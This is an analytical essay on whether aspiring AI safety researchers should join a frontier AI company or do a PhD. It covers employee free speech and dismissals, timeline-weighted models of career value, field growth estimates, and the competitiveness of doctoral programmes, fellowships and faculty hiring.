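A resignation in September 2026 complicates Krueger's claim. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. It is hard to imagine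 a new graduate who had spent those three years on a short doctorate getting that much attention for the same opinions.

But Coxon is a single extreme case, and many people had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before him. His posts drew attention partly because he was giving up his job, which he can't do repeatedly. A professor can keep making the argument for decades, and may be more useful to a government that wants advice on what to do next.

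### Can company staff speak?

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, casts doubt on Krueger's claim that companies don't support outspoken advocacy. In it, company employees warned that AI progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, later put the number of signers at nearly 1,400 and guessed that they were 8–10% of all employees at frontier companies.

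However, the statement is poor evidence that staff can disagree with their employers, because the employers largely agreed with it. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the idea in comments to CNN. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

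The organisers also made the letter easy to sign. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, admires its wording, which calls for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown and avoids spelling out the threat of extinction. People could sign without accusing anyone. In one copy with 1,171 signers, only 76 had added a personal comment.

What employees wrote after Coxon resigned is better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure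 and fear of less responsible competitors. At OpenAI, Tomek Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

About three weeks later, OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and their colleague Mikita Balesni. The company had suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with this person. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it also referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described, but did not say what it was.

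The researchers say they never received a written explanation. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak defends his contacts with METR by saying that talking to METR was his job. METR was investigating the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

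Outsiders can't tell who is right. On OpenAI's account, staff may say what they think of the company but must not share what they know about its models. That fits Bau's argument, since revealing trade secrets harms a company more than voicing opinions does. On the researchers' account, staff can be fired for voicing opinions too. In either case, a cautious junior employee would probably say less after the firings, particularly to outside evaluators. The three researchers worry that their dismissal has discouraged colleagues from speaking freely.

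Contracts used to be a more obvious obstacle to speaking out. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns except to the companies themselves. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous, The Hill reported. Until shortly before the letter, OpenAI had told departing staff that they could lose their vested shares unless they promised never to disparage the company. It dropped that policy once the public found out. Applicants should still read the exit terms before signing anything.

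California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees of large developers who work on critical safety risks. Their employers can't punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. This could cover many safety researchers, but it would do little for someone who posts on X or messages a friend at a nonprofit.

### Would a junior employee see anything worth reporting?

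Some people take company jobs partly so that they can raise the alarm if something goes badly wrong. Critics point out that companies worried about leaks will keep the most important information for senior staff, and will probably restrict access further as the stakes rise. Some insiders already say privately that they would speak out in an emergency, and a newcomer is unlikely to see more than they do. A whistleblower also gets only one chance, because the company can move them away from sensitive work even if the law prevents it from firing them. There may never be one obvious moment to act, because evidence that alarms an expert may mean little to a politician.

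The recent resignations partly support the critics. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026 and called for a change in its safety culture, had led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches. Few beginners would have such a wide view. Coxon was much less senior, but his main charges were about attitudes, which a new employee could notice within months without seeing secret documents. He said that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to get there first.

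Junior researchers can also find specific evidence of danger in their ordinary work, for example while reading records of what agents did during a test. A researcher who might be the first to notice an agent doing something alarming would normally tell a manager, and would need to go further only if the company ignored the report. That situation is worth being ready for, but it is a weak reason to choose a company over a university, because most people who take the job will never face it.

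## Should plans aim at the most likely arrival date?

A company job and a doctorate bring their benefits at different times, so which is better depends on when transformative AI arrives. Krueger and most of his critics agree that it is a mistake to choose between them based only on the most likely date. An unlikely date can matter more than a likely one if a person could make much more difference if AI arrived then.

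The better rule is to take the arrival scenarios one at a time, multiply the probability of each by the difference the plan would make if it came true, and add up the results:

value of a plan = sum over all scenarios of (probability of the scenario × difference the plan makes in it)

The probabilities come from a person's timelines, and the differences are that person's leverage. Most public arguments about timelines concern the probabilities, but Krueger and his critics disagree mainly about leverage.

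*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) contains a very simple version of the calculation. At the time, the pooled forecast on the website Metaculus was a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived and a 41% chance that it was more than about six years away. If work counts equally in every year before AGI and for nothing afterwards, a six-year delay leaves a career with 41/91 of its value, or 45%. The delay is then worthwhile if it makes someone a bit more than twice as useful. Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, didn't trust the forecast much and thought that how well a doctorate suits a person usually matters more. Benjamin Todd objected in the comments that a year of work now may be worth several times as much as one a decade later.

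In a June 2026 post for the blog *Multiplier*, Trevor Levin imagines a candidate considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027. The degree would make the candidate 40% more effective in each year from 2029 to 2036 and have no effect after that. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the candidate gets seven years of work without the degree, or five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness with it. Five times 1.4 is seven, so the two plans tie.

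Levin then replaces the single date with a spread of dates for the most important decisions about AI, taken from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Many of these decisions could come after AI has automated AI research, since people would still have to decide how to use it. The middle column below shows Greenblatt's figures. For the right-hand column, Levin gave work before 2029 triple weight and work after 2036 one-third weight, then rescaled the total to 100%.

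| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after weighting by leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

In the middle column, a candidate who does the degree loses the 15 points before 2029 but gains 40% of the 45 points from 2029 to 2036, which is 18, so doing the degree is slightly better. In the right-hand column, the candidate loses 44 points and gains 17, so doing it is clearly worse. Levin adapted his weights from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and he admits they could be totally wrong. But smaller weights could also favor skipping the degree, which stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years.

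A doctorate would do better than the master's in this example, because doctoral students publish research while the candidate here achieves nothing while studying. Still, the example shows that a modest change in leverage can reverse the answer even when the probabilities stay the same.

### Krueger's case for later dates

Krueger used the same rule to defend universities. In his 2022 update, he argued roughly as follows:

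1. It is a mistake to plan only for the date that seems most likely, because scenarios also differ in tractability and neglectedness.
2. If AI arrives soon, it is plausible that "we are just screwed", and then nobody's work makes much difference.
3. If AI arrives somewhat later, the problem is more tractable.
4. Many people plan only for the date they think most likely. For them that date is soon, so early arrival is potentially less neglected.

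All this favours work that takes time to produce results. Krueger thought training people at universities would probably be more valuable than direct work, even if timelines were fairly short.

He called hopelessness plausible rather than certain, so it gives his conclusion only limited support. If there is a 50% chance that nobody can do anything about early arrival, work on it loses half its expected value. That chance would have to be 95% for the work to lose 95% of its value.

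The claim about other people's plans is harder to check, because nobody seems to have counted how much safety work is aimed at each date. In his essay for Forethought, Ord shares some of Krueger's suspicion. He sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, and thinks people already working on AI risk may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. But he isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything people are working on. Levin's leverage-weighted figures put 44% of the weight before 2029, and he doubts that the field is far from the allocation they imply. If he is right, the focus on early dates that worries Ord and Krueger may be about right.

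### How neglected is early arrival?

Krueger judged how neglected an arrival date is by the share of today's plans that aim at it, while a critic commenting under his post judged it by the total effort the problem will have received by then. Many of today's researchers could plan for early arrival and the problem could still receive little total effort, because AI would arrive before most of the field's future researchers had joined.

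The commenter estimated that if the field kept growing at its current pace, a scenario 20 years away might receive almost 1,000 times as much total effort as one 5 years away. Based on neglectedness alone, work that helps in the 5-year scenario would then be about 1,000 times as valuable. The commenter's overall guess was much milder. For each decade later that a scenario arrives, lower neglectedness would divide the value of work on it by 20 and greater tractability would double it, for a net reduction by a factor of about 10. A second commenter, who had independently had the same objection, would have guessed a factor of 3 to 5 per decade but said 10 didn't seem crazy.

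These figures imply very fast growth. A 1,000-fold increase over 15 years is about 58% a year. A 20-fold increase per decade is about 35% a year, which over 15 years comes to only about 90-fold. The commenter didn't explain the difference, but growth that starts fast and then slows would account for it.

The best available check is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists organisations and estimates how many people each employs on safety. By its estimates, the field grew from 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, or 40% a year. The number of technical researchers grew from 300 to 600 over the same period, about 26% a year. A curve fitted to the technical figures since 2010 gives growth of 21% a year.

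All three rates are uncertain. The staff numbers are guesses from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and one reader suspected that the true total was 50–100% higher. The data behind the fitted curve also count each organisation's present staff in every year since it began, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. This overstates the field's early size and understates its growth. If the rates are roughly right, total effort on technical safety would rise about 7-fold in a decade at 21% a year, 10-fold at 26% and 29-fold at 40%, a range that includes the commenter's 20-fold.

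The 1,000-fold figure is much less believable. If the field grew 58% a year for 20 years, today's 1,100 people would become about 11 million. At 21% they would become about 50,000, which is easier to imagine if governments had come to take the problem seriously.

Even if most researchers now plan for short timelines, the later scenario still gets far more total effort. Suppose the field grows 21% a year, 90% of researchers work on early arrival for the next five years, and everyone turns to the later date if AI hasn't arrived by then. The 20-year scenario would still get about 30 times the effort of the 5-year one, compared with about 55 times if only half of researchers had worked on early arrival. So even if Krueger is completely right about what people are planning for, early arrival's advantage would shrink by a bit less than half.

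### Why less effort can mean more leverage

All of this depends on an extra researcher adding more to a small effort than to a large one. That is often true, but it needs an argument, because ten people may be able to move a heavy car that one person can't.

Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* begins with a problem that needs a fixed but unknown amount of effort. It might take anywhere from 100 to a million researcher-years, for example. If there is no reason to favour any part of that range, one can spread the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude. There is then a 25% chance that the problem needs between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years, another 25% chance that it needs between 1,000 and 10,000, and so on.

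If x is the least effort that could be enough and y the most, the chance of success after z units of effort is

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

and one more unit raises the chance by

1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)).

Each tenfold increase in effort therefore adds the same 25 percentage points, and the value of an extra unit of effort is inversely proportional to the total already there. Another researcher-year adds about 0.011 percentage points when the total is 1,000 researcher-years, and a tenth of that when the total is 10,000. The exact shape of the distribution makes little difference. A Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very hard cases, also gives this inverse relationship.

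Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied this reasoning to AI. He compared AI that arrives "soon" with AI that arrives "later" and asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate four ratios. Eight people estimated the ratio of the two scenarios' probabilities, and five estimated each of the other three.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
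| Probability, soon ÷ later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon ÷ later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total effort by the time AI arrives, later ÷ soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Effort so far, later ÷ soon | 3 | 1–10 |

His first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do. The value of an extra unit of work aimed at a scenario is then the scenario's probability, times the relevance of today's work to it, divided by the total effort it will receive. Relevance is higher for early AI because researchers have a better idea of what it will look like. Comparing early with later AI, the median estimates for these factors give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so direct work aimed at early AI is about three times as valuable, even though his colleagues thought early AI much less likely.

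In his second model, work attracts more work. If someone increases all the effort so far by 1%, and effort then grows exponentially from the larger base, the total will still be 1% larger when AI arrives, whether that takes 10 years or 50. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same chance of success however large the total is, so the amount of future effort doesn't affect the benefit of adding a unit of work today. That benefit depends on the percentage the unit adds to the effort so far. The ratio is now 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at later AI is about one and a half times as valuable.

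The two models make different assumptions about why the field grows. In the first, it grows whatever a researcher does, so each new researcher becomes a smaller part of the total, while in the second the researcher causes the growth and their contribution grows with it. Krueger's case for training students therefore resembles the second model, and a company researcher who publishes a useful safety method but trains nobody is closer to the first. Neither fits exactly, because a good paper can attract people to a subject and most of a professor's graduates won't start groups of their own. Cotton-Barratt chose the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

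The second model also depends on the growth continuing until AI arrives. If companies and governments eventually hire everyone who can do the work, training an extra student years earlier may have led to an earlier hire rather than an additional one.

Cotton-Barratt's results are less relevant to the choice of a doctorate than his critics' use of them might suggest. He defined "soon" as within 20 years of 2015 and "later" as the 50 years after that. A student who finishes a doctorate in 2032 would still have some time to work before the "soon" period ends in 2035. Cotton-Barratt wrote that the cut-off was somewhat arbitrary and that others could move it, but the estimates would have to change too. The ratio of 0.22 also implies only an 18% chance of AI by 2035, assuming it arrives by 2085. Kokotajlo and Ord would both put that chance much higher.

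The ranges in the table are another reason for caution. The first model's answer was 3.3, but it would have been about 0.1 using all the lowest estimates and about 150 using all the highest. Cotton-Barratt thought that using a different colleague's estimates might reverse the conclusion. He was more confident that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude better than the other. If so, an unusually good opportunity aimed at one date is often better than an ordinary one aimed at the other.

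### What if success is worth more at some dates?

The calculations so far treat success as equally valuable whenever it comes. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill drop that assumption in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough Forethought research note from January 2026. They consider three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

They point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world would otherwise go well. The value of the work is therefore the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the expected value of a future without a takeover. To estimate that expected value, each author guessed four probabilities for each date: that the world would avoid an extreme concentration of power, that it would avoid other catastrophes such as war or an engineered pandemic, that the people running it would have good enough values,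 and that it would not go wrong as those people worked out what they wanted and combined their preferences.

Taylor multiplied the four probabilities and found that the future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one. MacAskill got 1.54. The 2027 scenario scored lower mainly because rapid change would make it easier for a few people to seize power. The 2045 scenario also scored lower than the 2035 one, mainly because China would probably have more influence by then. Taylor calculated that 2035 was 1.93 times as good as 2045, and MacAskill calculated 1.58. However, Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note, which would reduce her ratio to about 1.75.

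On Taylor's figures, somebody who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer to work on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk there by more than 1.3 points. On MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 1.5 points. Both are small compared with the factors of 3 to 10 per decade in the comments on Krueger's post. Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the subject well and can start direct work at once exceed the threshold and should concentrate on short timelines. Donors should concentrate on dates nearer 2035, because there isn't time to hire and train enough people to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027. The note tentatively recommends that people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, plan for long timelines.

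The estimates are weak evidence, and Taylor and MacAskill say they might have got the opposite answer on a different day. Nearly all of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the probabilities about good values and how people act on them. Taylor calls her numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure of his for how people act on their values. If we count only the probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes, the 2035 future is 1.04 times as good as the 2027 one on Taylor's figures and 1.06 times as good on MacAskill's. Somebody who mainly wants people to survive and stay free of dictators can mostly ignore this adjustment.

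The note is more useful for its other reasons to doubt that short timelines have the most leverage, including that longer timelines give people more years to build up skills, money and knowledge before the critical period. Greenblatt gave reasons for the opposite view in a comment on Ord's Forethought essay. He argued that it is easier to design work for a world that has changed little, that riskier scenarios usually offer more chances to reduce risk, and that people think more clearly about the near future. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines transfers less well if AI comes early.

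### When would later effort be more productive?

People assume logarithmic returns when they lack better information, and Krueger could say that he has some. If an early date leaves too little time to solve the problem at all, researchers shouldn't join the effort just because few people are working on it.

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney describes how the overall risk from AI affects which arrival dates to plan for. If the risk is low, most of the danger lies in scenarios where advanced AI arrives unusually early, so people who want to prevent a catastrophe should work on those. If the risk is very high, the scenarios where people can still prevent a catastrophe may mostly be those where AI arrives late. Both conclusions follow from the idea that effort matters most when the outcome is uncertain, because extra help changes little if success is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

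The logistic, a standard S-shaped curve, expresses this exactly. If the chance of success is p, a small percentage increase in effort raises p in proportion to p × (1 − p). That product is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.05 when p is 5%, so a scenario with even odds is about five times as tractable as one with a 5% chance.

Suppose two scenarios are ten years apart and the later one has a 50% chance of going well. The table shows how low the earlier one's chance would have to be for its poor tractability to cancel out its greater neglectedness.

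| Growth of the field per year | Total effort after ten more years | Chance of success at which the two scenarios tie |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 times | 11% |
| 21% | 6.7 times | 4% |
| 35% | 20 times | 1.3% |
| 58% | 97 times | 0.3% |

On these assumptions, Krueger's argument for the later date works if he puts the chance of success under the earlier date at no more than a few per cent, or somewhat higher if the field's growth slows. Some people in the field are that pessimistic. His first critic, using a different curve, similarly concluded that tractability could outweigh neglectedness only for someone who knew almost exactly how much effort the problem needed, or who put the chance of success by default far below 1%.

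Returns can also increase when a task requires a large minimum amount of money or work. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million doesn't give anyone an appreciable chance of vaccinating the world, because distribution alone costs far more than that. Global Priorities Project describes the general case, in which a problem has one part of unknown difficulty and another that takes a known amount of work. Until that known amount is done, extra effort adds nothing to the chance of success.

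For example, suppose that making AI safe takes at least 10,000 researcher-years of routine work, plus an unknown amount of discovery. A field of 600 technical researchers growing 21% a year would supply about 4,500 researcher-years in five years and 16,000 in ten. If AI arrived in five years, one more researcher would make no difference. If it arrived in ten, the field would have about 6,000 researcher-years left for discovery, and an extra researcher would help. The 10,000 is only an illustration, and nobody knows whether safety requires a fixed amount of work near that size. Some parts of it probably do, such as an international agreement that achieves little until all the major powers have joined.

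Research can also take a minimum amount of time, however many people work on it. Todd, commenting on Lawsen's post, thought that 100 people working for one year would achieve far less than 10 people working for ten, because some results depend on earlier ones. He used this to argue for starting now. The dependence supports his argument if AI arrives late, since research begun today will be further along by then. If AI arrives in three years, the same dependence makes the problem less tractable, which supports Krueger's argument.

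*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that anyone who thinks one problem is 100 times less tractable than another must believe that the easier one is unusually easy, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the harder one. Krueger's remark about short timelines sounds like the third of these beliefs. But there is at least a rough plan for early arrival, which is to monitor and restrain AI systems that people can't fully trust, and use them to help with the remaining research. Someone who thinks this plan has a one-in-five chance of working has little reason to write off early scenarios.

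Counts of human researchers also leave out safety research done by AI, which could make up much of the total effort shortly before the critical period. If that happened regardless of when AI arrived, early arrival would be less neglected than the number of people suggests, and working on it would have less of an advantage. How much less would depend on how long people could use such AI before it became dangerous, and Forethought expects that time to be short if AI comes by 2027.

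AI might also be able to finish long projects that its arrival interrupts. Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda can direct capable AI towards a promising subject, because the AI can continue from what has been written down. If he is right, a doctoral student interrupted two years into a theoretical project would still leave something useful behind. This works only if somebody trusts the AI with the project and can check the results, and it is most useful for subjects that few other people have written about.

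### What should a beginner aim at?

Forethought's advice to concentrate on short timelines is for people who can contribute immediately. Someone who takes a company job in January 2027 will have less than a year before Forethought's earliest scenario ends, much of it spent learning, and a student who enrols that autumn will have a few months. Neither is likely to affect the outcome much, so the 2027 scenario gives a beginner little reason to prefer one route over the other, however probable it is.

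A scenario matters to the choice only if the two routes lead to different results in it. If AI automates research in 2045, people from both routes will have had nearly two decades to catch up with each other, although the one with the doctorate may still have a research group because of it. The routes differ most clearly if the critical years come around 2029 to 2032, when the employee could be doing good work inside a company while the student is still in training. Just after that, the student may have the advantage, particularly if the field needs research leads. A beginner's planning should therefore focus on dates several years later than an experienced researcher's, even if they agree about the probabilities.

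Delaney makes the same adjustment for age. He leans towards planning for the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived, but thinks that people already at frontier companies should plan for earlier dates and high-school students for later ones. The 30% date is around 2033 on Ord's forecast, shortly after a five-year doctorate would end. It is early 2029 on the Kokotajlo forecast published in early 2026, less than two years into the doctorate. Delaney calls the method very simplistic, and it does ignore most of the distribution, but it quickly shows how much a student's planning date depends on which forecast they believe.

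The penalties that Krueger's critics proposed are also smaller over a five-year doctorate than over a decade. If ten years of delay divides the value of work by 10, five years divides it by about 3.2. If ten years divides it by 3 to 5, as the second commenter suggested, five years divides it by 1.7 to 2.2. These penalties apply only to the impact that is delayed, and a doctorate delays only part of a person's impact. Lawsen pointed out in reply to Todd that someone who trains for five years gives up their most junior years of work, not five years at the height of their ability.

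The penalty could be smaller still for people who become research leads. Lawsen argued that if the field grows mainly by adding junior researchers, they will need direction, so people who can provide it may become more valuable. This is a reasonable exception to diminishing returns, but it applies only to students who go on to lead research, and companies train some leads too.

Ord thinks people in the field underrate work that takes five years or more to pay off, including doctorates and training students. He accepts that neglectedness can reduce the value of slow projects by more than the risk of finishing too late does. Even so, he guesses in his Forethought essay that if someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years to pay off, it would remain their best about half the time after they accounted for timelines. He reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than their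 next best, which is enough to outweigh a twofold or threefold penalty.

Students can also aim their research and their training at different dates. A doctoral student might spend the first two years testing safeguards for current models, which would help if AI came early, and still have the skills of a research lead if it came late. Delaney notes that switching from short-term to long-term work is easier than the reverse, because late arrival leaves time to change plans. Students who work only on questions that will matter in 2040 lose the chance to help if AI comes early, and their training is no better unless those are the questions their supervisor knows best.

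Todd suggested in the comments on Lawsen's post that if early, middle and late arrival were equally likely, the people working on safety might put 70% of their effort into early arrival and 15% into each of the others. One person can't easily divide a career in those proportions, but a field can if its experienced researchers do most of the urgent work while some of its newcomers train for longer.

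## How hard is each route to enter, and can one change later?

Many beginners can't choose between a doctorate and a company job, because universities and AI companies both reject most applicants. The order someone tries them in also matters, since most people in the field think it is easier to move from a university to a company than the reverse.

### Doctoral places

Computing departments in the United States and Canada accepted about one in eight doctoral applications in 2025. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, part of its yearly Taulbee Survey, counts 47,267 applications and 5,955 acceptances. The true rate is probably a little lower, because 141 departments reported acceptances but only 125 reported applications. Departments accepted about 16% of domestic applications and about 12% of international ones.

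These figures cover all of computing. The rate for machine learning is presumably lower, but nobody seems to publish it separately. In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, Bilal Chughtai (2024) warned junior safety researchers that machine learning programmes had become very competitive. He thought applicants might struggle to get into a good one without visible evidence of research ability and strong letters from established researchers.

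However, one in eight is the chance per application, and a person can send several. If eight departments decided independently, someone with average chances at each would have about a two-thirds chance of at least one offer. The real chance is lower because the departments all read the same letters and papers. But most of the work goes into the first application, so sending more takes little extra work.

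Competition has grown quickly. Among departments that report every year, applications rose 78% between 2022 and 2025, though some of the increase may come from people each applying to more departments. The number of new computer science students fell 15% in 2025.

Britain's centres for doctoral training, several of which specialise in safe or trustworthy AI, accept about 10% of applicants, according to a commenter on Chughtai's post. Another commenter thought grades mattered more at these centres than for places funded by a supervisor's own grant, which depend almost entirely on the supervisor's opinion of the applicant. Someone with ordinary grades who has already done good research may therefore do better by writing to supervisors who have grants.

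### Fellowships and company posts

The available figures suggest that fellowships are harder to get into than doctoral programmes. MATS made offers to about one in 18 applicants for summer 2026. According to a rejected applicant's comment on *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Winter 2026 Fellowship* (2025), ERA, an eight-week programme in Cambridge, had more than 3,000 applications for 30 places in its winter 2026 round, or more than 100 per place. That figure is hearsay, and a short funded programme that requires no degree probably attracts many applicants with little chance of getting in.

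No acceptance rate seems to be public for safety jobs or residencies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The closest figure is from Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, which reports that between 25% and 50% of fellows in earlier rounds received full-time offers. Anthropic planned its pilot for only 10 to 15 people, so a round of that size would produce about three to seven offers. Without the number of applicants, nobody outside the company can calculate an applicant's odds of getting a job this way.

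The formal requirements are low. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), which advertises the round starting in January 2027, lists strong Python programming as the main technical requirement. Applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience, though a background in safety or security improves their chances.

### Faculty posts

The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that departments tried to hire 388 assistant professors (the usual first rank on the tenure track) in 2025 and filled 303 of the posts. When departments failed to fill a post of any rank, they most often said it was because candidates had turned them down. The posts may still be hard to get, because several departments may be competing for the same few people. The association doesn't say how many people applied.

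About 55% of the new assistant professors whose previous job is known came from a doctorate or a postdoc, which would be about 170 of the 303. Departments in the same survey awarded roughly 2,200 doctorates that year, so there was roughly one first-time post for every 13 doctorates. The odds are better for a graduate determined to become a professor, because many graduates don't want to be professors and some find posts in other countries or other departments. The odds are probably worse at the top universities Krueger had in mind.

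The number of assistant professors in computing fell 6.6% in 2025, the only year since 2020 in which the numbers of assistant, associate and full professors all fell. Departments expect to have 11.5% more assistant professors within a year, if their budgets allow. The National Education Association's *Faculty Pay After the Pandemic* (2026) reports that many American institutions have had to freeze hiring or cut tenure-track posts, partly because of uncertain funding. But Higher Ed Dive reports that hiring of tenured faculty surged across American colleges in 2025, so some causes of the decline may be specific to computing.

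### Where do new AI doctorates go?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts people who earned AI doctorates in the United States and Canada and then took jobs in one of three sectors.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Companies hired about the same number each year, and nearly all of the growth went to universities. Industry's share therefore fell, although the report's list of highlights describes it as flat. Stanford HAI takes these figures as evidence against an academic "brain drain", a fear that Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) had described.

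That conclusion may already be out of date. Among all American computing doctorates, not just those in AI, academia's share of known first jobs fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, while industry's rose from 55% to 61%. A first job in academia is often a postdoc, after which people can still move to a company.

Few professors seem to be leaving for companies. Computing departments reported 267 faculty departures in 2025, but only 20 were for jobs outside academia, well under 1% of all faculty. Another 105 people retired and 101 moved to other universities. But the survey doesn't count safety supervisors separately, and there are so few of them that losing five or ten would matter. It also can't show how many people who would have made good supervisors never became professors, like Zellers, who turned down every faculty offer. Refused offers were a bigger problem for departments than departures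 to industry, although some candidates presumably refused because they preferred another university.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026?

American research funding became less secure in 2025, but spending had not fallen by the end of the 2024–25 financial year. The government suspended about $200 million of Princeton's research funding and later restored part of it. According to The Daily Princetonian (2026), the university's total revenue from sponsored research still rose 5.7%. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that research spending at the median American computing department rose 16%, to $10 million.

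Departments spend grants over several years, so the damage from grants they failed to win in 2025 would show up later. The federal government provides half of all research funding at American universities and nonprofits and funds a quarter of doctoral students, according to the Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026*. Before accepting a place, a student should find out who funds it and what happens if that grant ends early.

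Donors fund some safety doctorates directly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* describes a fellowship that gives students money for computing and conferences, and gives some of them up to $40,000 a year for living expenses for up to three years. Those chosen ranked in the top 1% of applicants, so applicants can't count on it. There seems to be no published total for philanthropic and government grants to academic safety research. Chughtai wrote in 2024 that grants for independent research had become much harder to get, which he counted as a point in favour of doctorates.

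Visas are a serious risk for foreign students, who made up about 64% of new computer science doctoral students in 2025. Someone could win a place and then be unable to take it up. Stanford HAI expects the number of foreign graduates to keep falling because the American government has revoked student visas and discouraged foreign enrolment. The company route can be closed to the same people. For example, Anthropic's fellowship accepts only applicants who already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. A commenter on Chughtai's post called American graduate study one of the easiest ways to get long-term permission to work there, though that was before the recent restrictions.

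The gap in pay is so large that a company will pay a promising newcomer at about the rate a university pays a senior professor. Anthropic's fellows receive $3,850 a week, which would be about $200,000 over a full year, although the fellowship lasts only four months. Full professors at American doctoral universities earned an average of $181,273 in 2024–25, according to Diverse: Issues in Higher Education's *Faculty Salaries Show Modest Gains but Remain Below Prepandemic Levels*. That average covers every subject, and computing professors probably earn more.

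Ordinary junior programming jobs have become scarcer. Stanford HAI reports that employment among the youngest software developers has fallen since 2024, even though AI hiring overall has grown, and links the decline to the automation of coding tasks. These jobs used to be a fallback for people who didn't get a safety job right away, and let them build engineering skills for the next attempt. In 2025, Fortune contrasted this scarcity with the options of AI doctoral students, most of whom could choose between jobs in academia, technology and finance.

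That favours a doctorate, but only if the demand lasts until the student graduates. There seems to be no figure for junior safety engineers, but demand for them may have held up better than demand for programmers in general, because OpenAI was increasing its safety effort in 2026.

### Is it easy to leave a doctorate?

Chughtai suggested that people who had just finished a programme such as MATS, and had no firm plans, consider applying for a doctorate. He didn't claim that all of them should do one. He estimated that applying takes a few days to a few weeks of full-time work, plus about $80 in fees for each university. One reader asked two chatbots, which estimated 37 to 59 hours for a single application. A commenter who had prepared machine learning applications in two weeks, and got an offer, thought this was far too high. The letters of recommendation are the slowest part because they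 depend on other people.

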